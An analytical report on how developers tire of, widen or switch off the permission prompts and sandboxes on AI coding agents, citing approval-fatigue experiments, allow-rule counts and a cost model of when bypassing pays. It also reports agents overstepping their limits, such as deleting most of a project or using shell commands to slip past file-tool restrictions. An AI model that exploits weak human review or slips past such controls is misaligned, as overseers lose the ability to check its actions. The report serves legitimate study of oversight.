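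*Stop manipulation*, a poster by the safety equipment maker Pilz, sets out the steps for preventing people from defeating an interlock. After the basic protective measures, the designer checks each operating mode, such as automatic running, setting up and test runs, for an incentive to defeat the interlock. If there is one, the designer tries to remove or reduce it by changing the design or adding another operating mode. Only if that fails does the designer make the interlock harder to defeat, for example by welding or bonding its parts in place.

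The separate modes matter because the same guard can be harmless in one and intolerable in another. A closed door doesn't bother anyone while the machine makes parts by itself, but it greatly hinders someone trying to see why the machine keeps jamming. In DGUV's later survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults as one of the tasks for which workers most often defeat guards. Testers of a similar tool, which lists 72 possible incentives, also found that the incentives could vary enormously between activities.

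An extra operating mode gives workers an official way to do an awkward task. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets conditions for such a mode. If a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the mode selector must shut out all other modes and allow dangerous movements only under reduced risk and only while someone keeps operating a control. If the designer can't meet all these conditions, other measures must make the area safe. The worker still bypasses the safeguard, but the designer has made the bypass less dangerous, and it ends when the worker switches back.

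The same regulation requires that guards "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". The European machinery directive in force when Apfeld and colleagues did their study already required this, so the requirement alone did not stop people from defeating guards in 12 minutes. Two neighbouring requirements address the motive for bypassing guards. Guards must obstruct the view of the process as little as possible, and they must allow essential work such as changing tools, if possible without being removed. None of this applies to the M1911 or its successors, because the regulation excludes firearms.

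### A simple cost model

Much of this evidence fits a simple comparison. For a person who has to approve an agent's actions, bypassing the prompts pays when

n·t·w > a·p·L

The left side is the daily cost of checking, which is the number of prompts a day (n) times the time each one takes (t) times the value of the user's time (w). The right side is the average daily loss that checking prevents. It depends on the chance that the agent attempts something dangerous on a given day (p), the part of the resulting loss that falls on the user (L), and the share of dangerous actions that the user would catch (a).

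Suppose a developer gets 100 approval prompts a day, spends ten seconds checking each and values an hour at $60. Checking then takes about 17 minutes and costs $16.67 a day. Suppose also that, without checking, the agent would cause a $5,000 loss once every 200 days, an average of $25 a day. With these invented figures, whether checking is worthwhile depends on the share of dangerous actions the developer catches. Catching all of them saves $25 a day, which is more than checking costs. If the developer catches only 13.6%, the share found in one experiment on approval prompts, checking averts $3.40 a day in losses, and the developer would save money by turning the prompts off.

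| Situation | Daily cost of checking | Daily loss averted for the user | Better for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, user catches everything | $16.67 | $25.00 | Checking |
| 100 prompts, user catches 13.6% | $16.67 | $3.40 | Bypassing |
| 20 prompts, user catches 13.6% | $3.33 | $3.40 | Checking, barely |
| 100 prompts, user catches everything but bears a tenth of the loss | $16.67 | $2.50 | Bypassing |

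The third row assumes that the 20 remaining prompts still cover all the dangerous actions, and choosing them that well would be hard. In the last row, the developer's employer or customers bear most of the loss, so checking is still worthwhile for everyone combined but not for the developer, who answers the prompts. Beautement and colleagues' interviews suggest that employees judge security rules in this way, by whether following them is worthwhile for themselves.

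A user can also approve prompts without reading them. A developer who says yes after one second spends $1.67 a day and catches nothing. Turning the prompts off would give the same protection for free. So a user who has stopped reading has little reason not to switch to bypass mode, except perhaps that someone might notice.

Adding prompts gives users more to check and, if people respond as they do to drug alerts, may also reduce the attention they give each one. Extra prompts can then make the system less safe, even if every one of them concerns a real risk.

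The comparison assumes that the user makes a new decision each day, but a doctor who overrides alerts out of habit isn't deciding. It also leaves out the influence of colleagues who expect everyone to defeat the guard and of a boss who ignores it when they do. Finally, it uses the true risk, while people act on the risk they believe in. If the developer in the example thinks the $5,000 loss will happen once in 1,000 days instead of once in 200, checking seems to save at most $5 a day, and even a developer who catches every problem will want to stop checking.

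The model also ignores the effort that bypassing takes and the punishment it may bring. Effort alone is not much of an obstacle, and changing a software setting takes seconds. Even the 12 minutes that German workers took to defeat a guard would cost $12 at $60 an hour, less than the developer in the example would save on the first day.

### Five predictions for AI controls

The firearm cases and the studies from other fields suggest five predictions about how operators will treat the controls on their AI agents, though some have stronger evidence than others.

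1. Frequent prompts lose attention. The more permission prompts an agent produces, the less carefully people will read each one, and they will approve some dangerous actions out of habit. This rests on the drug alerts. The pistol case contributes nothing, because a soldier either moved the thumb safety or didn't, and there was no request that he could approve without reading.

2. Those whom a control fits worst bypass it first. A developer whose builds keep failing in the sandbox should turn it off sooner than one who barely notices it. The pistol case supports this only weakly, since some left-handers kept using the lever and nobody has compared their bypass rate with that of right-handers. The German machines are better evidence, since workers mostly defeated guards for the tasks that the guards obstructed. Neither source shows who bypassed a control first, only who had the stronger reason.

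3. People fall back on a weaker protection before they accept none. Someone who turns off the prompts may keep the sandbox, or rely on being able to undo the damage. This prediction comes almost entirely from the pistol, where Ireland's father used the half-cock notch and others relied on the grip safety alone. The machine and hospital studies mainly describe the protection that people gave up, not what they trusted afterwards. The Machinery Regulation does insist that emergency stops be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", but that is a rule for designers and at most a hint about users.

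4. Bypassing grows with experience and becomes a standing setting. New users will approve actions one by one, and experienced users will have stored rules or bypass mode that they never switch back. The second half has good support from the German workers who left guards defeated after the special task was over, and from the Shanghai police, who disabled their safeties permanently. The first half is more doubtful. Apfeld and colleagues inferred it from the workers' low ratings of danger and did not follow anyone over time. With the M1911, practice could also work the other way, because some left-handers got quicker at using the lever and so had less reason to avoid it.

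5. Lowering the cost of complying reduces bypassing more than warnings do. Fewer prompts, or a sandbox that doesn't break builds, should achieve more than another message about the dangers of bypass mode. The low figure for light curtains points this way, as do the reminders that stopped fewer than one prescription in a hundred. The pistol case is suggestive at best, since nobody measured how two-sided levers or less noticeable safeties affected bypassing.

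The answers of safety specialists in DGUV's later survey only partly support the fifth prediction. Asked what helps most to stop people defeating guards, 72.4% chose intelligent guards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. Regular safety instruction got 43.8%, and guards that are easier to use got 41.5%. The survey recorded opinions about these remedies and did not measure their effects, and intelligent guards may also be popular because they get in the way less. But management commitment is neither a warning nor an easier way to comply. The same is true of a mandatory drug alert, which stopped nearly all the prescriptions it flagged. So even if the prediction is right, making a control easier to live with may not be the most effective remedy. Otto (2022) concludes in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* that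 supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are both easy to use and hard to defeat.

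## Approval requests answered without attention

A permission prompt can fail while it is still switched on. If a developer approves a command without reading it, the command runs and a log would record that a person approved it, even though nobody judged it. Checking the settings would not reveal this. Hospitals have the same problem when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode kept on the cart instead of the patient's wristband.

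Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The first prediction was that people would read less carefully as prompts increased, and would approve some dangerous actions out of habit. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. They say that a single job for Claude Code, such as restructuring a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts, and that users become "OK-button machines".

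### Approval rates

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. It did not explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands. When Claude showed users a plan before starting work, however, they rejected it 39% of the time.

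As with overridden drug alerts, a high approval rate proves little if most requests are harmless. The share of requests that a person refuses is

d·c + (1 − d)·f

where d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous requests the person refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests the person refuses anyway. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. Someone who catches every dangerous request and never refuses a harmless one approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who says yes to everything approves 100%. The two are almost impossible to tell apart by their approval rates. On the same assumption, at least 29 of every 30 refusals by Claude Code's users would concern harmless commands that they didn't want for some other reason.

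OpenAI's automated reviewer shows that a reviewer can approve most requests and still check them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the Codex sandbox. It refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no to Claude. But people can reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how many commands they should have refused.

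### One dangerous command per tester

Researchers can test whether people read permission prompts by including a request known to be dangerous. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

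The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that automated review had allowed.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
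| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Automated review and a person together would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 requests to stop one dangerous command that automated review had missed.

People also helped least with the commands that automated review missed. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to those of automated review, they should have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both testers and automated review to recognize as harmful.

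The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. This matches the predicted decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it determined when the command appeared. If the timing depended on how quickly testers worked, the late group may have included more people who clicked fast from the start.

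Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

Users may already have the habit of approving requests without reading them when they start using an AI agent. *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varied the wording and buttons of a consent request. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. A developer who has spent years clicking through such boxes may not read even the first prompt from a new agent.

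Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the user had approved an uninformative prompt. Prompts show a command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Anthropic calls its planted commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell how clear the danger was to the testers.

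Another possible reason is that the testers had nothing to lose from a bad approval, so in the previous section's comparison, careful checking could only slow them down. A developer guarding real files would probably catch more than 13.6%. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but this seems unlikely to have outweighed their lack of any stake.

The experiment also gave people little chance to use what they know better than a model. Wang and colleagues argue that agents still need human approval because only users know what they intended, and their written instructions often leave part of it out. A command to delete a folder may be fine in one project and disastrous in another. The testers were not working on their own projects, and the planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. A person might add more than half a percentage point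 on commands that only the project's owner could recognise as wrong.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made automated review the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people can't keep approving actions safely, but points out that automated review still missed 11% of the commands. He asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks through malicious text. Anthropic had conceded in March that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. These weaknesses probably couldn't reverse a gap as large as 75 percentage points for the average user, but they are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of the share of dangers developers catch.

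### An experiment in which people refused more

People did much better in an independently funded experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the goals the user had set and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

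One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused about 60% of the overreaching actions but approved 94% of the required ones, so they were reading at least some of the prompts. Not every approval of overreach was careless. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

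These participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, supervising was their only task, and they answered 18 prompts, at about eight seconds each. They should have refused more than a third of the requests, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones.

Yan's results don't show that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. The 44 participants in a second group saw only ten prompts, seven of them for overreaching actions, because a model had already let eight harmless actions through. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. The difference may be chance, and even 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

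The rarity of dangerous requests may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. When people look for something that is rarely there, such as a weapon in airport luggage, they miss it more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern to novices.

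Searchers could miss more targets when targets are rare because they get worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues write that the studies consistently support the second explanation. A developer who has seen 200 harmless commands may therefore read the next one and still need a stronger reason to refuse it. If so, people will get worse at catching the remaining dangerous requests as agents become safer. But reading a command is different from searching an image, and a miss rate of 30% is far below the testers' 86%, so rarity probably doesn't fully explain the testers' misses.

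### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

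One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike. "After that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. A third still reads each request and finds it exhausting. One participant often approves requests without much thought when rushing. But stories of agents going wrong made another interviewee more cautious.

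Skimming could be sensible if people slow down for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's experiment casts some doubt on this, because a clearly dangerous command should have prompted a closer look. But Anthropic's testers were working in a controlled environment, where three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they pay less attention. Neither the experiment nor the interviews show what the survey respondents would do with a dangerous command on their own machines.

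*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. They seem to adjust their attention to the risk, since the share was highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, though still 21%.

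Developers who review code carefully didn't reliably give approval requests the same attention. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, did seem to help. Developers who do this less often approved four risky kinds of action without close review.

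Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Careless approval may lead to the incidents that developers then know about, so the difference doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

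Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither followed anyone over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same reviewers' early and late decisions in a related task, reviewing code changes that agents submit to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The typical change had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

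Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this rise better than justified trust alone. Agents may also have started writing better code, although the rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time. Their study fills the gap left by Anthropic's comparison of different testers, but only for code review, which is slower than answering permission prompts. Even experienced reviewers approved fewer than 40% of the agents' changes, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

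### Pistols and medical reminders

The first prediction was right that people approve dangerous actions they should refuse, but it is less certain that the number of prompts is the main reason. Nobody could have learned this from the M1911, because a soldier who pushes the safety lever up out of habit is still fully protected, whereas a user who approves a permission prompt out of habit removes the protection.

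The closest firearm parallel is Fairbairn's worry that safeties make people careless. Yan's participants said they felt in control under every permission design, including the one in which they wrote rules in advance and then allowed the most overreach. This fits Fairbairn's idea that a safeguard can reassure people more than it protects them, but he was giving an opinion about pistols and had no measurements.

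Research on alarms and warnings is a much better precedent. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than 1.2 million software reminders to 112 primary-care clinicians about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Seeing more patients made no measurable difference.

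Ancker and colleagues also tested whether acceptance of reminders falls with time alone, and found no decline for six newly introduced reminders over the following months. That test was small, and an earlier study of alerts about clinical trials had found a decline of about 2.7% a week. But if the number and similarity of alerts matter more than how long people have been seeing them, developers might start reading prompts again when their agents send fewer and more varied ones. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these effects, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts had also spent longer in the session and had probably seen many similar requests.

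## Permissions widened, switched off or avoided with other tools

Developers who tire of permission prompts can allow more actions in advance, switch the prompts off, or do the work with a different tool. Prediction 2 was that the people a control fits worst would bypass it first. Prediction 4 was that users would bypass controls more as they gained experience, and would make the bypass a standing setting. There is a good deal of data on how bypassing changes with experience, but very little on how it relates to fit.

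### Allow rules for almost any command

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. The agent can write that code itself, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing everything.

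It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about half of that group did, or roughly 24% of active users.

An outside count fits the second reading better, though the first seems more natural. The security company UpGuard (2026) counted the general allow rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories.

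| Program | What it does | Files with a general allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Searches for files | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Fetches or sends data over the internet | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Sends code changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Runs Python code | 14.5% |
| `node` | Runs JavaScript code | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Runs any shell command | 2.6% |

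Fewer than a third of the files had any of the last three rules, even assuming that no file had more than one. But the share of users with such a rule could be higher, because a developer can have a separate file for each project. The share could also have grown since UpGuard published its count in January. Anthropic says the share it measured was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

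UpGuard's sample is unusual, because developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories. Some of the rules are less dangerous than they look. According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code in manual mode still ask for approval before `find` deletes files or runs another program, even if the developer has a general rule allowing `find`.

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of security, but the imbalance between allow and deny rules is partly due to how Claude Code fills these files. When a developer answers "don't ask again" to a prompt for a shell command, Claude Code adds an allow rule to this file, but no answer adds a deny rule. Developers have to write deny rules themselves, and may have put them in a different settings file.

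Broad allow rules can grant access that many developers say they would never give. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. Yet a general Python rule lets an agent run code that can read any file the developer can read, unless a sandbox prevents it. The survey respondents aren't the people in Anthropic's figures, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke their own principle. But a developer could easily do so by accident, because the rule names only a program and doesn't list the data that program can reach.

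### Why a rule outlives its task

German machine workers who bypassed a safety guard for a special task usually left it bypassed afterwards. A software rule that widens permissions for one task is even more likely to stay in place.

A developer who gets the same prompt for the fifth time while fixing a script can end the interruptions immediately by choosing "Don't ask again." UpGuard notes that the resulting rule can cover a command with any arguments, such as any Python script. Claude Code then keeps the rule for future sessions. Once the script works, deleting the rule would take effort and would only bring the prompts back. Nothing reminds the developer that the rule exists, because its only effect is to keep a message from appearing. The bypass on the German machines was easier to notice, since anyone walking past could see the metal tongue plugged into the switch.

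When the agent chains commands together, a single "don't ask again" from the developer can also save up to five rules, because Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval.

Software makers can make these approvals temporary. Anthropic says that permission to edit files in Claude Code lasts only until the session ends. OpenAI lets its internal Codex users approve a type of action for one session. By contrast, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules during automated review but keeps them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

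Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off the agent's delete protection so that it could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

This evidence supports the part of prediction 4 about standing settings, though mostly by showing how the software works. Neither Anthropic nor UpGuard reports how old the rules are or how often developers remove them.

### Sessions without prompts

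A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, according to the same June data from Anthropic. The figure counts sessions, so frequent users count for more than occasional ones. It also includes people who used the mode inside a container, as Anthropic recommends, and Anthropic doesn't say how many did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so the number who did may not be small.

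Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is a poor measure of workarounds, because it counts someone who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` the same as someone who never sees a prompt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely than new users to let the agent work without any manual approval. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed about 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

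Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's study, notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. They may have been watching an agent that made no mistakes, or they may not have been watching at all.

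The figure that would help most is the interruption rate in sessions without manual approval, which the study doesn't give. A rough calculation shows how high it would have to be if the change in supervision explained everything. Let a be the percentage of turns that users interrupt in sessions without manual approval, and m the percentage in all other sessions. If both stay constant as users gain experience, and both kinds of session have equally many turns, then

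0.2a + 0.8m = 5 and 0.4a + 0.6m = 9

The solution is a = 21 and m = 1, which means users would have to interrupt about a fifth of turns when the agent runs freely and almost none when it asks first. This is possible, but the gap is so large that something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger wasn't among the common reasons listed. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

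Watching an agent also protects less against sudden damage than approving its actions does. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but deleting a folder can take less than a second. A user who is watching has time to stop the agent from pursuing a bad design, but will probably notice a deletion too late to stop it.

Developers who give their agents more autonomy don't seem to compensate with other precautions. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers gave their agents with the safeguards they used, and found no significant link in any of 110 comparisons. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more approvals given without close review.

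So both readings of Anthropic's figures are probably partly right. Experienced users still supervise the quality of the work, but many stop checking individual commands.

It is less certain that experience causes the change. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work without approval prompts from the beginning, while people who disliked doing so may have used the agent less and never reached 750 sessions. Manual approval was also the default then, so part of the rise may reflect people finding a setting they already wanted.

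Some of the extra freedom may have been justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Some experienced users also return to closer checks when more is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who chose automated review because he wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to malicious text. For work on live infrastructure, he switches to a stricter mode and verifies each action by hand. He is one of a few customers Anthropic chose to feature, but his case shows that someone who likes a permissive setting may still switch it off for riskier work.

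All these usage figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default. New users who start without manual prompts have less reason to use bypass mode, so it may now be less common.

### Controls that don't fit the work

The most direct evidence on misfit comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). More than two thirds came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software problems. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories of cause using 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels by hand.

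Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it had any effect.

Zhong and colleagues found that a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to 41 reports, including one in which it blocked access to the computer's graphics processor. Some of the 41 may not involve blocked work, because the count also includes sandboxes that leave the files inside them exposed. They also found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely.

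Prediction 2 would lead us to expect this, since the developers whose work fits the sandbox worst see the offer most often. But Zhong and colleagues don't say how many users disabled the sandbox for this reason. Their reports also share a weakness with the pistol stories, because developers who put up with the offers and kept the sandbox had little reason to post.

In 80 reports, users had let all actions run without prompts. Zhong and colleagues say these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The similar percentages don't establish that working without prompts is as safe as working with them, because the reports cover many products over two years and nearly half don't describe confirmed harm.

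Windows users of Codex were once in much the same position as left-handed soldiers. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025. Users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or choose full access, which had no restrictions. On other systems, the sandbox let Codex do routine work without asking, so users had less reason to want full access.

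The isolation tools built into Windows didn't suit Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One was designed for apps whose access needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may run any program a task requires. Another creates a separate, disposable desktop, but Codex has to work on the user's real files. OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox.

If prediction 2 is right, Windows users should have chosen full access more often than Mac users, and the gap should have narrowed once the sandbox arrived. This comparison would be a much better test than anything in the firearm record, because people mostly don't choose their operating system for its effect on Codex's permissions. Wiesen gives no figures for either group.

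The new sandbox created a smaller problem, because setting it up requires administrator rights. OpenAI offers a weaker version for people whose employers block that setup, so a strict company policy can leave an employee with less protection.

Step-by-step approval suits long tasks poorly on any system, because each additional step can bring another request. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The sample came from businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic says one likely reason for the drop is the larger number of steps, but adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It used a model to make the estimates and found that the model sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

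Users may also want rules that the built-in controls can't express. Developers often write instructions for Claude Code in a plain-text file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads but the harness doesn't enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 of these files and identified 870 security rules. Only about 4–16% had a matching built-in control, depending on how strict the comparison was. A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials", which names a particular command, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because none can recognise a secret in the files being saved.

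The sample consists of public files that GitHub's search ranked highly, and Yan's method missed about a third of the security rules in the files that an annotator read in full. Even so, the result makes the scarcity of deny rules look less like carelessness. Many developers may want to forbid certain things but have no way to do so, and so leave them to the model.

### Other tools

People can also replace a control with one of their own. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated watching for approval prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. He dropped it when Anthropic released automated review. Zhou was trying to avoid most of the prompts while keeping the protection,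 much as the Shanghai police replaced the safety lever with an empty chamber.

An employee can avoid an employer's controls more completely by using an AI tool that the employer hasn't approved. A company can ban bypass mode in Claude Code, but the ban doesn't affect another company's agent. Whether this supports prediction 2 depends on why the employee switches. An employee who switches because the approved agent can't build the project is reacting to a misfit, but one who simply likes another model better would probably switch even if the approved agent had no controls.

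Most developers already use more than one agent, so they could easily switch to avoid a control. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91.1% used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three. Many had reasons unrelated to permissions. For example, 59% matched models to particular capabilities, and 39% often reached a usage limit before finishing a task. Wu and colleagues don't report whether employers had approved these agents, or how often, if at all, developers switched agents to escape a prompt or a sandbox.

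Doing a step by hand avoids the agent but keeps the decision with a human. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues recalled an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, though it was working in a confined environment. This practitioner asks the agent to justify any deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to carry it out personally. Anthropic built a similar option into automated review. For actions that the reviewing model should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, a developer has to run the command personally or leave automated review.

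Agents also get past controls. In 77 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools didn't cover shell commands. The operators hadn't chosen this gap, so these reports aren't evidence for or against either prediction.

### Who does the bypassing

A proper test of prediction 2 would compare how often people bypass a control when it fits them well and when it fits them badly. None of these sources makes that comparison. Anthropic breaks down its auto-approval figures by experience, but not by operating system, project type or how often the sandbox blocked a command.

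Wu and colleagues come closest to comparing types of user. They asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers. Differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%, whereas on German machines the task mattered a great deal. Wu and colleagues suggest that the activity may matter little because many agents apply permissions to a whole session or project, so a developer can't easily give more freedom for one kind of work than for another.

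Developers may differ because the controls fit some people's projects poorly and obstruct them more often. Temperament or habit could equally explain the differences, and the survey did not measure how much the controls obstructed each person. Most of the variation (70.3%) was related to neither the developer nor the activity.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. The questions were about answering prompts rather than switching them off, but the result is a reason not to assume that people keep their controls where the danger is greatest.

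Almost all of this evidence concerns software work. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the actions in Anthropic's sample from its customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The healthcare company Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, but Vorwerck's account quotes only an engineering manager and has no figures on how other staff set their permissions.

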